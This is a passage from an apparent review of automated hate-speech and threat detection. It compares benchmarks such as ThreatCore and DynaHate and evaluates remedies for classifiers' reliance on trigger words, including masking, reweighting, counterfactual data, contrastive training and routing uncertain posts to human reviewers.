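About 84% of ThreatCore's implicit threats are synthetic, so the results mostly measure how well models recognise veiled threats written by other models. Those may be tidier or more theatrical than what a stalker or an extortionist writes, and they can't depend on a private history between two people. Grok-3 and Qwen also helped generate the test data, which could have made the test easier for them, although neither did notably better than the other models. Separate scores for the roughly 800 implicit threats from real posts would be more informative than the combined scores,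 even with a wider margin of error.

The benchmark covers only English, and each model's figures come from the best of five prompts, so they slightly overstate its performance. The models tested are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-3 were ordinary commercial models a year or two earlier, and the researchers left out larger open models because they lacked the hardware. The newest models may do much better on implicit threats, particularly those that can be inferred without private knowledge. Their results on hate suggest that any test of this should also measure false alarms.

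### High scores from an easier question

Language models trained on threats have scored much higher. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) trained three open models on 915 threatening texts and varying numbers of non-threatening ones. When there were roughly as many non-threatening texts as threatening ones, Mistral and Llama 2 classified between 92% and 96% of held-out texts correctly, while BERT and a classifier based on word counts got about 80% right.

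Their non-threatening texts, however, were all texts that earlier annotators had labelled as not hateful. About two thirds of the threats came from a hate speech dataset, so a model could do well by separating hate from ordinary conversation without ever learning what makes a hateful text a threat. The test contained no "Lock her up!" and no insults without a threat, which are the cases that confused the models on ThreatCore. (Bruni and colleagues later found that 14% of the threats taken from that dataset weren't threats by their definition.)

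The choice of harmless texts could have created another shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues took these texts from the same hate speech dataset as most of the threats in half of the experiments, and from a separate collection in the other half. With 5,000 harmless texts, the word-count classifier had an F1 of 0.56 when they came from the shared source and 0.72 when they came from the separate one. Mistral's F1 rose only from 0.84 to 0.87. The word-count classifier may have scored higher with the separate collection because it had partly learned to tell the two collections apart, which would be easy if they differed in topic or style. The separate collection may also have contained milder texts. Mistral seems to have depended less on such differences, but each test included only about 90 threats, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

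Someone could test whether these models recognise threats by running them unchanged on the real posts in ThreatCore, after removing the ones that came from the models' training data. The hateful posts that aren't threats would show whether the models had learned more than the difference between hate and ordinary talk, and the implicit threats would show how much the models depended on violent words.

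### Openly worded threats that stay online

Some threats stay online even though a simple word search can find them. For its report *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, searched X, formerly Twitter, for phrases such as "burn the mosques" and "kill Muslims". It found and reported 464 posts published by US-based accounts between January and September 2026. Of these, 160 called for mosques to be burned, 110 called for Muslims to be killed, and the other 194 described Muslims as vermin, a cancer or something similar. None used coded language. Earlier in the year, the group had reported 30 anti-Muslim posts to X, and the company removed 11 of them, according to the think tank's *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online*.

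These posts should not be counted as classifier misses, because people outside X can't tell why they stayed up. A classifier that relied only on violent words and group names should have given "burn the mosques" a very high score. X may have set its threshold for action even higher, limited the posts' reach without deleting them, or not scanned them at all. A human reviewer may also have left a post up after a user reported it.

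The search can't show how often X fails either, because it finds only the posts that X left up. If X had automatically deleted 50,000 similar posts, the 464 left up would mean a miss rate below 1%, and if it had deleted none, the rate would be 100%. The search also couldn't have found a veiled threat against a mosque, such as a post with the time of Friday prayers and a remark that the doors open inwards.

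## What reduces reliance on words, and whether fewer cases are missed

Researchers have mostly judged remedies for word shortcuts by whether they reduce false alarms on harmless posts that name a group, such as "I am a gay man". A remedy can do that and still miss more hateful posts, so it also needs to be tested for whether it raises recall on posts from new sources, about new targets or in new wording. Few papers report this directly.

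### Deleting or masking the words

The crudest remedy is to remove the words from the training data. Ramponi and Tonelli tried this with identity words that their annotators had judged spurious, such as "muslim" and "women". They either deleted the words or masked them, replacing each with the same placeholder. They left the test posts unchanged.

Deleting a word can shift the model's reliance to the words that remain. If "Muslims should leave" is labelled hateful and loses its first word, the model learns to associate "should leave" with hate. Masking turns the post into "XXXX should leave", so the model can associate hate with the placeholder instead, which never occurs in a real post.

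For a BERT model trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, the results were:

| Identity words in the training posts | False alarms on harmless posts that mention a minority | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40.2% | 67.7 |
| Deleted | 21.7% | 67.0 |
| Masked | 11.6% | 63.1 |

Averaged over all twelve pairs of different platforms, masking halved these false alarms, from 24% to 12%, and lowered macro-F1 by about 2 points.

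Ramponi and Tonelli did not report how many hateful posts their models missed, but macro-F1 was lower for the masked model in eleven of the twelve pairs. If those masked models had kept their recall while raising fewer false alarms, macro-F1 would have gone up. They must therefore have missed more hate, unless they flagged more of the harmless posts that mention no minority.

The increase could be large. Suppose a quarter of Stormfront's harmless posts mention a minority, and the Twitter model flags 2% of the other harmless posts with or without masking. The published scores would then imply that recall fell from about 54% to about 27%. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show that recall can halve when macro-F1 drops by 4.6 points.

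Masking is likely to make the model miss some hateful posts. The model learns to associate hate partly with the placeholder instead of the word it replaced, so "Muslims" no longer raises the score of a real post such as "Muslims should leave".

Ramponi and Tonelli also masked spurious words that don't refer to identities, such as "people" and "country", expecting this to help the models on new platforms, but average macro-F1 hardly changed. They drew these words from the 200 highest-ranking tokens, which cover only a small part of a platform's typical wording.

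### Penalising reliance on a word

A gentler approach leaves the words in place but discourages the model from reacting to them on their own. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, first measure the importance of a word w in a text x:

φ(w) = average of [ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

Here s is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". A language model repeatedly replaces the words around w with other plausible ones, and φ is the average over these versions. It therefore captures what the word does in general, whatever its neighbours are. Training then minimises

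L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the usual loss, the sum covers the identity terms in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "Muslims" raises the score by 1.5 on average and α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.25, or 0.225. The model can avoid it by bringing the average effect of the word to zero, and it can still let "Muslims" raise the score in some contexts and lower it in others.

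Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab and from Stormfront. They measured recall on held-out posts from the same site. They measured false alarms on New York Times articles that contain identity terms, assuming the articles were not hateful. For comparison, they also deleted the identity terms from both training and test texts.

| Method | Gab: recall | Gab: false alarms on news | Stormfront: recall | Stormfront: false alarms on news |
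|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 66.8% | 22.2% | 54.4% | 7.7% |
| Terms deleted | 60.1% | 10.2% | 57.0% | 7.5% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 16.8% | 54.3% | 6.1% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 9.9% | 54.4% | 4.6% |

On Gab, deletion and the strong penalty cut false alarms by about the same amount, but deletion also lowered recall by nearly 7 points. Deletion did not lower recall on Stormfront. The penalty's apparent gain in recall is too small to rely on, because plain BERT's recall on Gab had a standard deviation of 7 points across ten runs.

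The penalty looks better than deletion, but this experiment can't show whether it helps in new contexts. The hateful test posts came from the same sites as the training posts, and the only test on a new source contained no hateful posts, so it couldn't measure missed cases.

The penalised Gab model gave more importance to words such as "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting". These are better evidence of hate than the name of a religion, and people use them against many groups. But a model that depends on them is still relying on words, and it has no more basis for flagging the comment about the Syrian families and the daughter who stays indoors.

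Zhou and colleagues tried a related method on tweets. They trained a simple model using only how often a tweet contained listed trigger words, combined it with a full model during training, and then discarded the simple model. Because the simple model already accounted for what the words could predict, training pushed the full model toward learning from everything else. When the list contained profanities, the false alarm rate on tweets with such words fell from 65% to 44%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, as described earlier.

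They also tested for missed cases, using 3,000 hand-written sentences, 300 of them toxic but almost free of swear words. One was "Cheese is made by french people who smell." The full models trained this way had a higher F1 than a plain model, but none of the models did well. Reducing reliance on swear words helped a little, but the models still did not recognise most insults that lack them.

Another method, filtering, keeps only the training posts that are hard for a model to classify, on the theory that the easy ones teach shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues kept the hardest third of their tweets. False alarms on tweets with neutral identity terms fell from 10.2% to 6.3%, but results on the sentences without swear words did not improve. In Ramponi and Tonelli's tests, a similar filter raised macro-F1 in only two of the twelve platform pairs.

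### Giving small groups more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group of 200 comments has little effect when 130,000 others mention no identity. Surana compared two ways of changing this, using DistilBERT and CivilComments. In both, a group is a combination of identity and label, such as "toxic and mentions Muslims".

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each comment by

w = N / (G × n)

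where N is the number of training comments, G the number of groups and n the size of the comment's own group. With 160,000 comments in 20 groups, a comment from a group of 200 gets a weight of 40, while one from a group of 130,000 gets about 0.06. Toxic and harmless comments about Muslims then count equally in total, so the word "Muslim" alone no longer predicts the label.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training to favour whichever groups the model handles worst. It is the training counterpart of worst-group accuracy. After each batch, the weight q of a group with loss L changes as follows:

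q ← q × e^(ηL)

Surana set η to 0.001. If one group has a loss of 0.7 and another 0.1, the first group's weight relative to the second's grows by 0.06% per batch, and by about 82% after 1,000 batches.

The table gives the BPSN and BNSP measures described earlier. A low BPSN suggests false alarms about a group, and a low BNSP suggests missed cases.

| Comments about | BPSN: plain | BPSN: reweighted | BPSN: Group DRO | BNSP: plain | BNSP: reweighted | BNSP: Group DRO |
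|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Christians | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Men | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |

Both methods improved BPSN for every group and worsened BNSP for every group where Surana could measure it. A toxic comment about women ranked below a harmless background comment 4.6% of the time with plain training and 14.8% of the time with reweighting. At a fixed threshold, that change would tend to produce more misses.

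Both methods mostly moved comments that mention a group, including toxic ones, down the ranking relative to other comments. AUC within each group stayed about the same, so the models were no better at separating toxic from harmless comments about the same group. Developers who adopt such a method because BPSN improved could easily overlook this.

The improvement in false alarms is also less reliable than it appears from BPSN. After plain training, the classifier gave scores above 0.9 to only 0.5% of harmless comments that mention white people, compared with 10.4% after reweighting and 9.3% after Group DRO. One of these comments condemned "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville". A site that automatically removes anything above 0.9 would wrongly remove far more of these comments with either method than with plain training.

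This was a weak test of Group DRO, because comments that mention no identity still held 83% of the group weight.

### Adding contrasting examples

Developers can also change the training data. Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Neither "black" nor "selfish" alone determines the label, so the model has to use the words in combination.

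They trained one model on about 90,000 public texts, a second on those texts plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. The table gives the models' average precision on a separate sample of that traffic.

| Training data | Hate | Threatening hate | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public texts | 0.417 | 0.393 | 0.165 |
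| Plus synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.093 |
| Plus labelled traffic | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped considerably with both kinds of hate, but they lowered the score for graphic violence. Labelled traffic helped with hate about twice as much, though slightly less of it was added. This is unsurprising, because the test texts came from the same source. Texts in OpenAI's traffic were much longer than those in typical public datasets and often contained example prompts, so the model also learned what the texts it would classify looked like. Labelling data from the place where a classifier will run may be the most effective remedy here, but it works by making the context familiar, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would do better in an unfamiliar one.

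Average precision also combines misses with false alarms, so the size of the gain in recall is unknown. The developers could not fully remove the bias, and their model still tended to give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay". *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports a similar problem: all but one of the detectors tested in 2026 did poorly on texts about gay people, largely because of false alarms.

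When labels are scarce, unlabelled text from the new source can help. Markov and colleagues added a second small network, a critic, that looks for differences between the model's internal representations of public texts and of OpenAI's traffic. Training solves

min { L_c + λ × max L_d }

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, L_d is the difference that the critic finds, and λ is 0.01. The critic tries to make the difference as large as possible, while the model tries to classify texts correctly and keep it small. A feature that mainly marks a text as an academic tweet, such as "#", should therefore lose influence.

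With public labels only, this method raised average precision on threatening hate from 0.393 to 0.643, a larger gain than the synthetic examples gave. On hate, it raised average precision from 0.417 to 0.491. Once the model was also trained on labelled traffic, the method made almost no difference on threatening hate and did slightly worse on hate. It seems most useful for a new service that has plenty of text but few labels.

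Adding synthetic training text can lower or raise performance. It got worse when Markov and colleagues added twice as many machine-written examples as they had labelled ones, with labels taken from the prompts. *PersonaHate* took more care with labels, using several judges to label positive and negative remarks that eight LLMs wrote about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 invented people. Training Llama 3.1 (8B) on a balanced selection of 67,000 remarks raised its average F1 on four other datasets from 70.7% to 78.4%. For poorly detected groups, training on all the groups also worked better than training on one group at a time.

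That is encouraging evidence of transfer, although the measure is again F1, not recall. One of the four datasets, HateBenchSet, consists of LLM-written text about 34 groups, so it isn't very different from the training data. The pipeline may also have inherited gaps from Perspective API. Its hateful personas came from posts on the message board 4chan that Perspective had scored above 0.7 for identity attack, which leaves out people whose hate Perspective does not detect.

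### Examples written to fool the model

Templates only address weaknesses that developers already know about. To find others, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had 20 trained annotators try to trick a classifier (*Learning from the Worst*, 2020). The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 texts from eleven public datasets. The annotators typed in texts and immediately saw how the model labelled each one. The researchers then trained a new model with the added texts, and the annotators tried to trick that one. Four rounds produced 41,255 texts, known as DynaHate.

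From the second round on, half of the texts were counterfactual edits, which change a text as little as possible while reversing its label. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council", or turn an attack into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK".

| Round | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% |
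| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% |

Misses fell sharply after the first round and then levelled off, while false alarms kept falling until the third. The annotators were getting better at tricking the models, so the models may have improved even while the miss rate held steady. Over the three rounds in which annotators recorded the type of hate, the models missed 46% of subtle or implicit hate, compared with 18% of threats.

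A fixed test set gives a fairer comparison. On the texts reserved from round four, the first two models both had a macro-F1 of 61, the third 75 and the fourth 76. The third model was the first trained on edited texts, but the researchers also copied that round's data a hundred times to give it more weight, so the edits may not account for all of the improvement.

On HateCheck, overall accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth, which got 95% of hateful cases and 93% of harmless ones right. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the round-two annotators had received a list of known weaknesses much like those HateCheck tests. The researchers also found 21 near-identical sentences in their dataset and HateCheck, but the similarity in design probably matters more than these matches.

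Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, used these texts to test whether training on edited examples has drawbacks. They trained one BERT model on original texts and another on a roughly even mix of original and edited ones. They tested both models on HateCheck and on 1,490 real tweets containing identity terms. They did the same for sexism, with different training texts.

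| Test | Misses: original texts | Misses: with edited texts | False alarms: original texts | False alarms: with edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, real tweets | 44% | 24% | 36% | 43% |
| Hate, HateCheck | 35% | 13% | 24% | 8% |
| Sexism, real tweets | 64% | 33% | 16% | 37% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 57% | 41% | 32% | 49% |

Misses fell in every row, which is some of the clearest evidence that a remedy can raise recall on data from a new source. On real tweets, however, false alarms also rose. Suppose a site has 10,000 tweets that mention a group, 200 of them hateful. At the rates in the top row, the edited texts would help it catch 40 more hateful tweets but cause it to flag 686 more harmless ones. Sen and colleagues did not compare the models at equal false-alarm rates, so some of the change may be equivalent to lowering the threshold.

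The edits may explain the false alarms. If an annotator makes a sexist sentence harmless by changing "women" to "people", only that word differs between the two versions, and the model can learn that "women" makes a sentence sexist. Sen and colleagues found that edits to identity words generally produced the most false alarms, and recommend mixing them with other edits, such as adding a negation or changing "hate" to "adore". OpenAI's templates carry the same risk, because a sentence about a "black blanket" and its counterpart about a group also differ only in the subject. A model trained on them also needs plenty of harmless sentences about groups.

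HateCheck was the only hate test set with fewer errors of both kinds. More than half of the edits in the hate data changed emotional words, and many HateCheck templates also differ from one another in their emotional words. A developer who had checked only HateCheck would have concluded that the edited data had no drawbacks.

Sometimes it is better to correct the labels. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into a dialect associated with white Americans. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier no longer rated it toxic after the rewrite, they changed its label to harmless. They changed 954 labels, and the false alarm rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, the largest reduction of any method they compared. But they made no changes from harmless to toxic. Finding misses would require looking for hateful posts that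 annotators had labelled harmless.

### Training on what a post implies

Contrastive learning addresses implicit hate more directly. It trains a model to place texts with similar meanings close together in its internal representation and texts with different labels farther apart. Muhamad and Sari used the *Latent Hatred* corpus, in which annotators had written out what hateful posts imply. They added this term to the ordinary loss:

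L_triplet = average of max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + m)

Here d⁺ is the distance from a post to its implied statement, d⁻ is the distance to a post with the opposite label, and m is a margin. For harmless posts, which have no implied statement, they used a copy of the post with some words replaced by synonyms as the matching text. They chose a post with the opposite label that was farther away than the matching text, but by less than m.

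For the comment "Three Syrian families on our street now, so my daughter stays indoors", the implied statement might be "Syrians are dangerous", and the near miss might be a version in which the daughter has someone to play with. If d⁺ is 0.40, d⁻ is 0.45 and m is 0.20, the loss is 0.15. The model can reduce the loss by moving the hostile comment closer to the implied statement and further from the friendly comment, even though the two comments share most of their words.

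The table gives macro-F1 for models trained on *Latent Hatred*.

| Model and training | *Latent Hatred* | SBIC | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| BERT, implied statements | 78.3 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| BERT, SharedCon | 78.4 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| HateBERT, ordinary | 76.5 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| HateBERT, implied statements | 76.4 | 65.0 | 60.8 |

SharedCon is an earlier contrastive method that groups similar posts with the same label and needs no implied statements. Both methods improved scores on new datasets but hardly changed them on the dataset used for training, so testing only on that dataset would have missed their benefit. A variant that used only synonym copies improved BERT by 2.3 points on SBIC and 1.5 on DynaHate, compared with 4.5 and 5.9 for implied statements. The implied statements therefore seem to have helped in a way that synonym copies did not.

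Implied statements helped models trained on SBIC less, adding between 0.2 and 2.1 points on the other two datasets. Even the best score on SBIC in the table is more than 18 points below that of a BERT model trained on SBIC. Muhamad and Sari don't report recall, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fewer misses.

The error analysis shows that the model still relied on words. It placed a post calling immigrants rats close to the sentence "Rats are disgusting", and also close to one objecting to the phrase "immigrants are disgusting", because it matched the vocabulary without recognizing who was attacking whom.

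### A written policy instead of training

For a company that uses an LLM, the cheapest way to try to correct these errors is to edit the model's instructions. The company might tell the model to flag contempt that is only implied and to allow posts that quote hate to condemn it.

Instructions don't guarantee that the model will apply the policy evenly. Wang and Song found that adding a definition that names sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap for women. They also report that Hy4 Preview passed the statement "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate commentary on immigration policy. A company could add a rule about such statements, but would have to check that the rule didn't also catch ordinary arguments about immigration.

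A prompted LLM is also not necessarily much more accurate than a trained model. On the four datasets used for *PersonaHate*, small models trained on its synthetic remarks reached an average F1 of about 78%, close to that of prompted commercial LLMs. An LLM's main advantages may be flexibility, which matters most when the policy changes often, and wider background knowledge, which matters most when a post relies on an allusion.

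### Sending uncertain posts to people

Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes only on the posts they see. A common rule sends them the posts on which the model is least confident. If p is the model's probability that a post is toxic, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The model's confidence is therefore 0.55 for a post scored 0.55 and 0.91 for a post scored 0.09.

This worked well overall on Surana's test comments. Plain DistilBERT misclassified 5.35% of the 20,000 comments, but only 0.75% of those left after the 30% with the lowest confidence were set aside. About 965 of the 1,070 errors were therefore among the 6,000 comments that would have gone to reviewers.

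The benefit was uneven. Among the comments the model kept, the error rate was still 11 points higher for those mentioning white people than for those mentioning no group. With Group DRO, setting aside uncertain comments did not reduce the overall error rate, because the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. A company that changes its training method should therefore recheck that its review rule works.

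The individual errors Surana describes are confident false alarms, but the same reasoning applies to misses, because a model that relies on words gives a low score to a hateful post without the expected words. The homophobic comment about two dads at the school gate scored 0.09 in the one-word model, so a rule that sends reviewers the posts scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 would not send it to them.

Making the scores more accurate as probabilities would not solve this. Suppose 10,000 posts each score 0.02, and exactly 2% of them are hateful. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the site sends none of the posts to a reviewer and so misses 200 hateful ones. Given what the model can detect, each post is probably harmless. To find the 200, reviewers would have to read all 10,000 or have other information that separates the hateful posts from the rest.

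Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring posts would show that such misses exist, but it is slow. In OpenAI's experiments, 0.17% of randomly chosen texts were hateful, compared with 3.09% of those chosen with the model's help. In a batch of 2,000, that would be about 3 hateful texts compared with 62, but the model would have confidently missed few of those 62.

A second model can sometimes catch what the first misses. In Wang and Song's audit, Hy4 missed 30 hateful templates about women that it flagged for at least one other group. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had only two misses of this kind, so sending posts to reviewers when the two models disagreed would probably have exposed most of Hy4's misses. This works only when the models miss different posts. If both pass a post because neither recognises the allusion, no reviewer sees it.
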